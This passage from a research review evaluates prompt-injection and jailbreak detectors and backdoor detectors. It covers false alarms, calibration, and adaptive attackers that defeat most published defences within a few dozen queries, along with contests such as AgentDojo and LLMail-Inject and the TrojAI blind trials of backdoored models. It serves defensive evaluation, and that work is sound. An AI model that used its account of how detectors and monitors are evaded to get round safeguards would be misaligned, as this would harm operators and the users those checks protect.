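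The evidence for this explanation is limited because only these two detectors had enough public training data to check, only nine InjecAgent attacks were not found in PIGuard's training data, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in age, size and design. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same attacks, one with the attacks as short prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

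### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Li and Liu had already shown that single words can cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked at longer harmless prompts on topics such as computer security and system prompts. They selected 872 by topic from public collections and added 600 written to resemble attacks. Two people judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

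Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 examples. The best, based on DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 and a false-positive rate of 1.2% on the ordinary test set. It flagged 31% of the publicly available security-related prompts and 48% of the specially written ones.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three detectors, over five training runs each, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false-positive rates that met the F1 target averaged between 23% and 28%. In one run, the DeBERTa detector scored about a third of the harmless look-alikes at 0.9 or higher, so these errors were not borderline.

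Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts but left many on the public ones. As in Liu's results, the detectors improved on text like their training data and much less on text from elsewhere. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on look-alikes from public sources would close the gap.

These rates don't estimate false alarms in live use, because few users write mainly about security. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless prompts resembled the public set and the rest resembled the ordinary test set. The DeBERTa detector would then flag about 1.8% of harmless prompts. If half the harmless prompts resembled the public set, as they might in a tool for security engineers, it would flag about 16%.

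The DeBERTa detector's F1 of 0.988 also depends on the base rate, because F1 includes precision. About half of the prompts in the ordinary test set were attacks. With one attack in every 10,000 prompts and the same error rates, F1 would fall to about 0.02.

### When the best detector depends on the setting

Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on the same small set of prompts and compared them in four settings. They ranked the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts. A different type of detector led in each:

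- On prompts from the training sources, RoBERTa led with about 0.95, with or without added rules about the structure of attacks.
- On harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, DeBERTa led with 0.75.
- On injections mixed with harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, a simple word-frequency model led with 0.81.
- On the large injection set described earlier, a model that compares the meaning of texts, combined with the structural rules, led with 0.73.

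Some of these leads are too small to matter. DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by only 0.005 in the second setting, and both scores varied by several times that amount between training runs. The change in the third setting is more convincing, since the word-frequency model beat DeBERTa by 0.08 there, although it had trailed by about 0.26 in the second setting.

The performance of ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda ran without retraining, changed even more between settings. At a 1% false-positive rate, it had the highest recall of the detectors they compared on the large injection set. At the same rate, it caught no attacks when they were mixed with harmless prompts containing suspicious words. An operator who tested it in only one of these settings could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

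### Thresholds and calibration on new data

Akinrele and Gowda suspected that poor calibration caused some of these failures, but did not measure calibration. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of inputs with a score of 0.2 are attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined calibration and what happens when an operator sets a threshold on one kind of data and uses it on another.

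Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, with each detector's threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts sent directly to a model. At these thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of planted instructions that changed the form of the model's answer, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji. False alarms also increased in the indirect-injection test, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15%.

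Resetting the threshold on those harmless documents would bring the false-positive rate back to 1%. But the three detectors would then miss between 68% and 100% of the planted instructions, because attacks and harmless documents received similar scores. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B missed 81% of the instructions that changed the answer's form. But its ROC-AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with an acceptable false-positive rate. An operator who sees only the miss rate cannot tell whether to change the threshold or the detector.

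Biswas also found that the attacks the detectors missed had scores very close to zero, which a downstream system could take as strong evidence of safety. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, and any missed attack had to score below the threshold. Missed attacks scored lower still on average, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Sending uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch few of these attacks.

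In the study, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a standard calibration error of 0.06 on scams and misinformation planted in documents, which looks good. Biswas calculated the same error for the attacks alone and got 0.91, but this second figure does not measure calibration in the usual sense. The set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. It would also be useless, because it could not tell attacks from harmless documents. The example shows only that good calibration does not mean a detector can find attacks.

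The most useful part of the study tested whether the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the 210 documents with planted instructions to two small open models with no other defence and asked for a summary. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. Of the attacks that succeeded on the larger and smaller models respectively, ProtectAI v2 had missed 64% and 68%, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% and 53%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had missed nearly all of them.

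Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. On the larger model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator therefore could not ignore the missed attacks on the assumption that they would fail. But the consequences were often mild, since success could mean no more than an unwanted emoji. Biswas did not test agents that could send money or files.

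### Security, cost and usefulness

Wang and colleagues compared jailbreak detectors by measuring how often attacks succeeded against the whole system, as well as delay, memory use and false alarms. They ran nine guardrails in 13 set-ups to protect Llama-3-8B-Instruct from nine types of attack. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

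With no guardrail, the attack success rate averaged 24%. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict, reduced it to 13.5% when it checked prompts. Three of the nine attack methods could revise their prompts in response to the guardrail, so this average only partly reflects fixed prompts. On the other six, GuardReasoner reduced the average from about 10% to 4%. SmoothLLM, which alters characters in copies of the prompt and compares the responses, raised the overall average to 30%.

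The share of attacks that get past a guardrail can differ greatly from the share that succeed. The first version of Prompt Guard let through an average of 60% of attacks, but only 16% succeeded, because the protected model refused many of those that got through. The same guardrail in front of a more compliant model would probably allow more harm.

Guardrails that protected well often had drawbacks. GuardReasoner used the most memory and was among the slowest, while most of the other guardrails added no more than half a second of delay. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check prompts, flagged 22% of harmless prompts chosen to sound toxic.

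Wang and colleagues averaged five measures into one score, after rescaling each so that the worst guardrail got 0 and the best got 1. Prompt Guard came first. The version of GuardReasoner that checks prompts came last, despite having the lowest attack success rate. Delay and memory make up two-fifths of the score, and leaving them out would put the version of GuardReasoner that checks responses first and move Prompt Guard to the middle of the list. The ranking therefore depends on how much the operator cares about delay and memory. It also depends on which guardrails are compared, because adding a very slow one would make the delays of all the others look better.

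### Why the studies cannot be combined into one ranking

Four of these studies tested Prompt Guard 2, with very different results. It caught 37% of indirect injections in Fomin's test. In Liu's test, the larger version caught 69% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 10% of those in BIPIA. The larger version flagged almost none of Liu's harmless tool outputs, but it flagged 15% of Shire and Kim's harmless inputs that resembled attacks and 19% of the harmless prompts containing suspicious words in Biswas's test.

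Much of this variation comes from different thresholds. Shire and Kim used the default of 0.5, Liu reset the threshold for each benchmark, and Biswas used 0.004 for the larger version throughout. The researchers also disagreed about what counts as an attack. Fomin included plain harmful requests, which Meta did not design Prompt Guard 2 to catch. Biswas removed planted instructions such as a request to recommend a book, arguing that a detector may be right to ignore them. Wang and colleagues counted harmful responses, which depend on the protected model as well as the guardrail.

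Results from different studies can agree when the conditions are similar. Liu and Biswas both used BIPIA, and both calculated recall with the threshold set to a 1% false-positive rate on the test's own harmless documents. With Biswas's two groups of attacks combined, recall was about 12% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 1% for ProtectAI v2, compared with 10% and 0.7% in Liu's test. The results differ more for the smaller Prompt Guard 2, which had a recall of at most 3% in Biswas's test and 32% in Liu's. The studies selected different attacks and documents from BIPIA, which may explain the difference, but neither tested this.

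### What a static test can rule out

A static test can give an operator good reason to reject a detector. An attacker who can revise an attack can also use the original, so if a detector misses nearly all the published attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate, a more determined attacker will do at least as well. A high false-positive rate is even stronger evidence, because false positives come from harmless use and don't depend on what attackers do. A company whose agent resembles AgentDojo's could reject PIGuard at its default threshold because the detector would interrupt 60% of harmless tasks. The same result would not justify rejecting PIGuard for a service that only screens emails like those in BIPIA.

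A high score doesn't show that a detector will catch other attacks. Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injected outputs on τ-bench, but those outputs contained only 62 different attack instructions. Even if the 62 were a random sample of the attacks in circulation, the detector could miss up to about 5% of such attacks, at 95% confidence. Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. In a small trial by Munirathinam, another of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after the attacks were revised.

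## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the detector

Munirathinam's trial was small, but larger studies since 2017 have also found that detectors often fail once attackers revise their attacks.

### The record on images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images, taken from seven papers, against three simulated attackers. The first did not know a detector was in use. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew how the developers had trained it but had neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.

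The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no protection, three forced the attacker to change the image slightly more, and two helped only with simple images such as handwritten digits. Six were much less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them. One of the other four caught 98.5% of that attacker's altered digits, but the fully informed attacker evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed when there was no detector.

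Researchers then began to attack their own defences before publishing them. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. The simulated attacker had full access to the model, as the designers had assumed when they claimed robustness. All but one of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

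The new attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues were judging the designers' tests and did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how many published defences would fail. Still, a designer's statement that a defence survived adaptive attacks is weak evidence without details of what the attackers tried.

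Defending against adversarial images remains an unsolved problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same history and finds no defence that combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

### What changes with language models

In tests on images, researchers could limit how much the attacker changed each pixel, for example to 8/255, and compare two defences at that limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no such limit exists for language models, because a jailbreak can be any text of any length. Success is also harder to define, since people disagree about which responses are harmful. Human experts are still better than software at finding the worst-case prompt, whereas software is better at finding the worst-case image. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence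 of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive". A *defence-adaptive* attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, for example by reading a detector's source code before sending a single email. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker may know nothing about the defence but tries something, sees what happens and revises, for example by rewriting an email two hundred times until it gets through. An attacker can be only one of these, but the strongest attackers are both.

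Iterative attackers depend on feedback, so their access to the system matters. Even among black-box attackers, some see the probabilities or scores that the system assigns, while others see only its final output. Scores help an attacker because they show whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of adaptive attacks on language-model defences, written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. It tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

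The defences included special prompts, models trained on known attacks, separate detectors, and two methods that rely on a secret. One of these two was DataSentinel, the known-answer check described earlier. The automated attacker got past it in every case and made the protected model perform the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The other was MELON, which runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. On one model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its full design and code.

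Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such systems. Their results therefore don't apply to these designs, which limit what a hijacked agent can do but also restrict the tasks an agent can perform.

Four of the twelve were detectors that screen text: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. The test used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The automated attacker could see the detector's score and verdict, and had up to 800 queries for each combination. The table gives results for agents based on two models. "Static" is the success rate of a standard AgentDojo attack, and "tasks done" is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

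| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |

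GPT-5 Mini without a detector resisted every static attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of cases. A tester who used only static attacks might have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks the most, but the Gemini agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. This is consistent with the high false-positive rate Liu found for PIGuard on AgentDojo's tool outputs. A detector that interrupts so much work will also stop some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's advantage would remain at a threshold users could accept.

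The attacks also needed few queries. Against the Gemini agent, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no detector and between 21 and 46 with one. These medians exclude the cases in which the attacker failed, so they somewhat understate the effort. Even so, the detectors seem to have multiplied the attacker's work by three or four at most.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the twelve defences, because they used different benchmarks for different defences and chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The four detectors faced much the same test, but their order is still uncertain because the software ran only once on each case and its results varied a lot between runs. The figures for Protect AI also leave out some attacks that became impossible because the detector removed the information the attacker wanted. The results are therefore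 a poor basis for choosing between the detectors, although they are good evidence that each one can fail often and at low cost.

More than 500 people also attacked the AgentDojo defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which defences were in place. People and software both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the software succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them tried each combination, while the software had one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the software.

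The contest also shows why the success rate per attempt can mislead. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place and 9% without it. This is probably because different people entered the two challenges, or because some had learned what worked by the time they reached the second, rather than because the detector helped the attackers.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own careful attack. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, and devise attacks on them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%. Adaptive attacks used to require a lot of skilled labour. This result suggests that they now require less, so the need for such labour may no longer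 offer protection.

### An output filter that leaked nothing

One simple defence has survived a long adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a login token, in a model's system prompt and tried to extract them with an automated attacker that could only send messages and read the replies. The attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its approach after each. The attacker and the target both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

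The successful defence was an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, spread over three runs. The other single defences all suffered a near-complete leak:

| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input detector (pattern rules and a language-model classifier) | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal the secrets | 49 |
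| Markers showing which text comes from the user | 84 |
| Instructions giving the system prompt priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a shorter test would have made all of them look much better. Their ranking is less certain, because how long an attacker takes to break through depends partly on luck.

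The filter had an unusually easy task. Its developer knows exactly which strings must not get out, and a harmless reply will almost never contain a random login token, so the filter can be strict without causing many false alarms. The filter is also ordinary code that compares text, so no prompt can make it ignore a match, even one that gets the model to reveal a token.

Few other attacks leave such a clear sign in the output. If an injection makes an email assistant forward a contract to a stranger, the outgoing message may look just like one the user wanted to send. Harmful instructions can take too many forms to list in advance. Even for secrets, it is often simpler to keep them out of the prompt and let separate software use them, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

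The perfect score also depends partly on how the study defined a leak. It counted only exact matches with the secrets, the assistant's name or longer passages of the system prompt, and these are what the filter blocks. A reply that conveyed a secret in an altered form would have passed the filter and been counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that they did not test attacks spread over several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells the AI testing tools the paper recommends.

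Their broader conclusion, that defences relying on the model always break, is stronger than their data support. They also tested all the defences except the output filter in combination. Each had failed within 277 rounds when used alone, but the combination lasted 500 rounds without leaking a complete secret. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10, whereas one complete secret would have scored 0.30.

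### When a large collection repeats one attack

A developer can save every attack that works in an adaptive test and use the collection to train or test a defence. The number of attacks in the collection can be a poor guide to its value. He et al. ran two automated tools for attacking agents, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

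The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They used three attacks that were not used in training, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task. Against the most effective attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks and the other copy failed on 27.5%.

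He and colleagues suspect that the tools found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not in strategy. To check, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the strategies in each tool's collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. As the collections grew, RL-Hammer's coverage soon levelled off, and PISmith's stayed flat or declined.

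The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, which varied the model and the training method. However, Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the main result is a difference between 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already beat the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The other three differences are only one or two tasks each. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that extra attacks made the model worse, though it is better evidence that thousands of extra attacks need not bring a clear benefit.

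He and colleagues also built a tool that is rewarded for finding new strategies. Training on its collection gave the lowest failure rate in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%. But this collection was also the largest, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of size.

These experiments trained agents, not detectors, to resist attacks, but detector developers have the same reason to want varied attacks. If a vendor says a detector stopped 10,000 attacks, a buyer should ask how many different strategies those attacks used.

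### How much effort a test should allow

Most of these defences failed when attackers had enough attempts, so judging them depends on how many attempts a fair test should allow. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some real security, such as encryption, relies on attacks needing too much computation. But they accept this only when the computation needed is beyond existing technology, so they don't count a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours.

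Google's researchers give a more practical reason in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They assumed no rate limits or monitoring so that their results would not depend on the details of one product. They note that the products have further protections, which affect how often attacks succeed in practice.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff goes further and argues that detectors don't work. Schulhoff, one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, points out that the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has a million zeros, so a detector that catches 99% of attacks still leaves an almost endless supply of them. This argument is weak, because nearly all possible prompts are gibberish and their number does not show how hard it is to find one that works. The adaptive tests are much better evidence. Nasr and colleagues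 draw the milder conclusion from them that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a defence.

Other researchers want tests to include the limits that real attackers face. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because attackers have to pay for access and repeated suspicious queries may expose them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to model extraction, where usage quotas, monitoring and account enforcement also restrict the attacker. It adds that some attackers can get around these controls, so they may be able to make more queries than the provider's official limit allows.

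Detectors can differ greatly in how many queries an attacker needs to defeat them. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), an automated attack with only black-box access defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but it needed about 660,000 queries. So many of these triggered the classifiers that a range of real systems would have banned the attacker's accounts. In another study, an attack on Prompt Guard needed only a few dozen queries. The two studies had different goals and are not directly comparable, but a table that listed both detectors as "broken" would hide this gap.

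*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real intruders cannot see the parameters of a network intrusion detector, and cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using the standard white-box methods in a real intrusion. This is a good reason to test simple attacks too, but a weaker reason to leave out sophisticated ones, since a victim may never learn how an attacker produced a particular input.

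The attacker's strength can change how well a defence appears to work. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks against its 70-billion-parameter version and reached a 96% success rate with up to 800 queries. He et al. used a four-billion-parameter attacker against the eight-billion-parameter version and reached 12.5% with up to 248 attempts. The smaller target explains part of this gap, because the same attacker succeeded only 17.5% of the time even without a defence. A reader who saw only the 12.5% figure could mistake it for strong protection.

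Several researchers have tried to build the attacker's effort into the result. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries by human testers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a field such as chemistry. *TRACE* (2026) calculates

cost per success = average effort per target / attack success rate,

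and divides the cost with the defence by the cost without it. Suppose attackers average 20 attempts per target without a defence and succeed on 80% of targets. Each success costs 25 attempts. If a defence raises the average to 100 attempts and lowers the success rate to 20%, each success costs 500, and the defence has made attacks 20 times as expensive.

Equal budgets also make comparisons between defences fairer. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another, so it gives every defence identical tasks. But it leaves out adaptive attackers, whose attacks necessarily differ from one defence to the next. A test that includes them can instead give each attacker the same number of queries and the same access. *Fair ASR* (2026) finds that many published comparisons of jailbreaks keep each attack's original search settings instead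 of equalising budgets.

The appropriate standard depends on how the operator uses the detector. Query limits and bans do little to protect a detector that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard, because an attacker can practise on a private copy without querying the operator's system. An attack developed this way might still fail on the complete system, but Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker broke detectors even without having the trained versions. Limits matter more when the detector runs only on the operator's servers and the operator watches for repeated flags.

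Attackers can also reuse an attack that was hard to develop. If an attack takes 660,000 queries to develop and then gets forbidden answers to 1,000 questions, development averages only 660 queries per answer, plus the final request for each. The operator can keep that average high by finding and blocking the attack soon after its first use.

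## Blind trials and public attack competitions

The attackers in most adaptive tests are researchers who set out to break particular defences, so the results depend on their skill and choice of targets. Blind trials and public competitions reduce this dependence on a single team. In a blind trial, an outside evaluator runs the detectors on data that the detectors' developers never see. In a public competition, hundreds of members of the public attack the same systems for prizes.

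### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

The fullest blind comparison of detectors comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Contracted research teams built the detectors, and NIST tested them with several partner laboratories. The work began in 2020 and ran in rounds, each covering one kind of model, such as image classifiers or models that answer questions about a text. Outside teams could also enter.

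For each round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published a training set so teams could build and tune their detectors, and kept a test set on their own server for the leaderboard. Most rounds also had a holdout set, which the evaluators used to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set. This was a risk because teams could submit an entry roughly every 12 hours. Each score gave them a little information about the hidden models, and they could keep whichever changes happened to raise it.

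The test models never left the evaluators' server. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. The server copied the container to an isolated virtual machine with no network access, ran it on the hidden models and reported the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators did not send the test models to the teams because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme wanted to test software. The drawback was that research code, which usually runs with its author nearby to fix problems, had to run unattended. A small practice server let teams find faults before the real test.

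The evaluators produced 19,264 models for the rounds. The largest had nine billion parameters, but most were much smaller. One round on classifying the sentiment of texts had 2,664 models, while the three rounds on large language models had only 194 between them, about 1% of the total. One of those three tested detectors on 12 hidden models. The evaluators also published fewer example models as the programme went on, to encourage more general methods. Teams had 1,000 to learn from in the first round, in June 2020, but only 11 or 12 in the language-model detection rounds of 2024.

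### What the detectors scored

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always assigns a probability of 50% scores about 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345 or lower. If a detector assigns a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor, the penalty for that model is −ln(0.001), or 6.9. Capping all probabilities at 95% cuts the penalty to 3.0. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without finding more backdoors. The evaluators later made ROC-AUC the main metric because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

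The table shows results from six rounds, only for detectors that met the quality criteria, including a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. The last column gives the average result across the best team's qualifying detectors.

| Round | Models in test set | Teams above the cut-off | Best team's average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 2 | 0.92 |
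| Locating objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 6 | 0.96 |
| Locating objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 3 | 0.99 |

These scores show that software can find many planted backdoors in models its developers have never seen. But they are the best results, not typical ones. In February 2023, the next two teams averaged only 0.76 and 0.72, even with their better detectors, and the 0.99 in the last row comes from a single detector. The scores also don't measure how many backdoors a detector would find at a false-positive rate a buyer could accept.

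The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 between the two image-classification rounds does not show how much detectors improved, because the models and triggers had changed too. The evaluators tried to measure the improvement by running older detectors on the newer models, but after an upgrade to a standard software library, the older detectors could not load the models.

### Overfitting and poor transfer between rounds

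Testing on hidden models exposed detectors that had memorised the published ones. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from a team called Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training set but beat the round's target on the hidden models. Tests on the published models alone would have ranked the three early entries above the later one.

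The teams that the evaluators examined did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have revealed the test set.

Many detectors worked well only in the round they were built for. The evaluators took entries from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from all three. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. TrinitySRITrojAI's February detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had more success across rounds, as some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

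The task was the same in all three rounds, so the change that made these detectors fail was much smaller than a move from images to text. Reese and colleagues report that the teams had to do significant work to adapt a technique to a new kind of model. A buyer who runs a detector on an unfamiliar supplier's model should therefore expect worse results than those on the leaderboard.

### False alarms

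False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. If a classifier already tends to confuse two road signs, a small patch may be enough to change its output, and a detector can wrongly flag this weakness as a backdoor. Teams had to add filters to remove such alarms, many of which came from ordinary classification errors. Natural trojans, the shortcuts that models learn without an attacker, make it even harder to distinguish planted backdoors from ordinary weaknesses.

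The evaluators tried to reduce the problem by making their models as accurate as possible and resistant to adversarial examples. This made the comparison fairer, since detectors got less credit for flagging models that were just bad. But it also made the test easier than real use, because many models that companies download have had no such treatment and may cause more false alarms.

In a March 2021 round, some models that the evaluators had labeled clean turned out to be poisoned, and the evaluators left that round out of their later analysis.

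### How the backdoor was made affects the score

A detector's score can depend on how the evaluators planted the backdoors. While preparing a round on models that recognise malicious Android apps, the evaluators tried several existing detection methods. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 on models whose triggers came from one particular procedure. It would have looked better in a test without that procedure and almost useless in a test that used no other.

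It can be hard to predict which backdoors will be difficult to find. Some image triggers in TrojAI were colour filters applied to the whole picture. In the September 2022 round, the better detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without such filters than on those with them, even though filters should be a problem for detectors that look for a small patch. A filter may be easier to detect because it changes so much of the image.

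In one round with language models, the evaluators trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. The models learned the phrase so well that they often completed it from its first word alone, which made the backdoors very easy to detect. For a later round, the evaluators trained models to change the content of their answers instead. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to the question, often in words that had not appeared in its training data.

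Weight analysis is easier when an inspector can compare a fine-tuned model with the original, so the evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, but this was too expensive for large language models. Scores for weight analysis on small image classifiers and on large language models therefore come from tests that differ in the models' training history as well as their size.

The evaluators also looked for general features that make a backdoor hard to find, with mixed results. In February 2021, detectors did worse on less accurate models, but in September 2022 they did worse on more accurate ones. The settings the evaluators could vary in the February round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had tested about 300. Some of the apparent patterns may therefore be due to which models they happened to train.

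### What the trials can tell a buyer

A test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models is good for comparing detectors because it measures both false alarms and missed backdoors with as few models as possible. But precision falls sharply when backdoors are rare, as it does for attacks in live traffic. If a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct on TrojAI's even split, but fewer than 1% would be correct if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

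The test sets were also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that a buyer would need. If half of the 288 test models in February 2021 were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. For the language-model round with 12 test models, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39%.

The backdoors may also differ from those a buyer would face. In that language-model round, the evaluators used a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. A saboteur might accept a less reliable backdoor if it was harder to find. The programme also left out backdoors built into a model's architecture, reasoning that a buyer could notice an unusual design. Even in the later rounds, teams usually had a few published examples of the kind of backdoor they were seeking, which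 a real supplier would not provide.

### Human attackers against named detectors

TrojAI's evaluators fixed the backdoors in each round before the detectors ran, so no attacker could revise a backdoor after a detector found it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which attackers could revise their attacks after detection. Microsoft and several partners ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message that its user had not asked for. To succeed, a participant's email had to reach the assistant, escape detection and make the assistant send the right text to the right address. In the hardest setting, the assistant's message also had to include a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

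Participants knew which defence they faced and could read how it worked. After each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, but they could not see the assistant's reply. There was no penalty for failed attempts.

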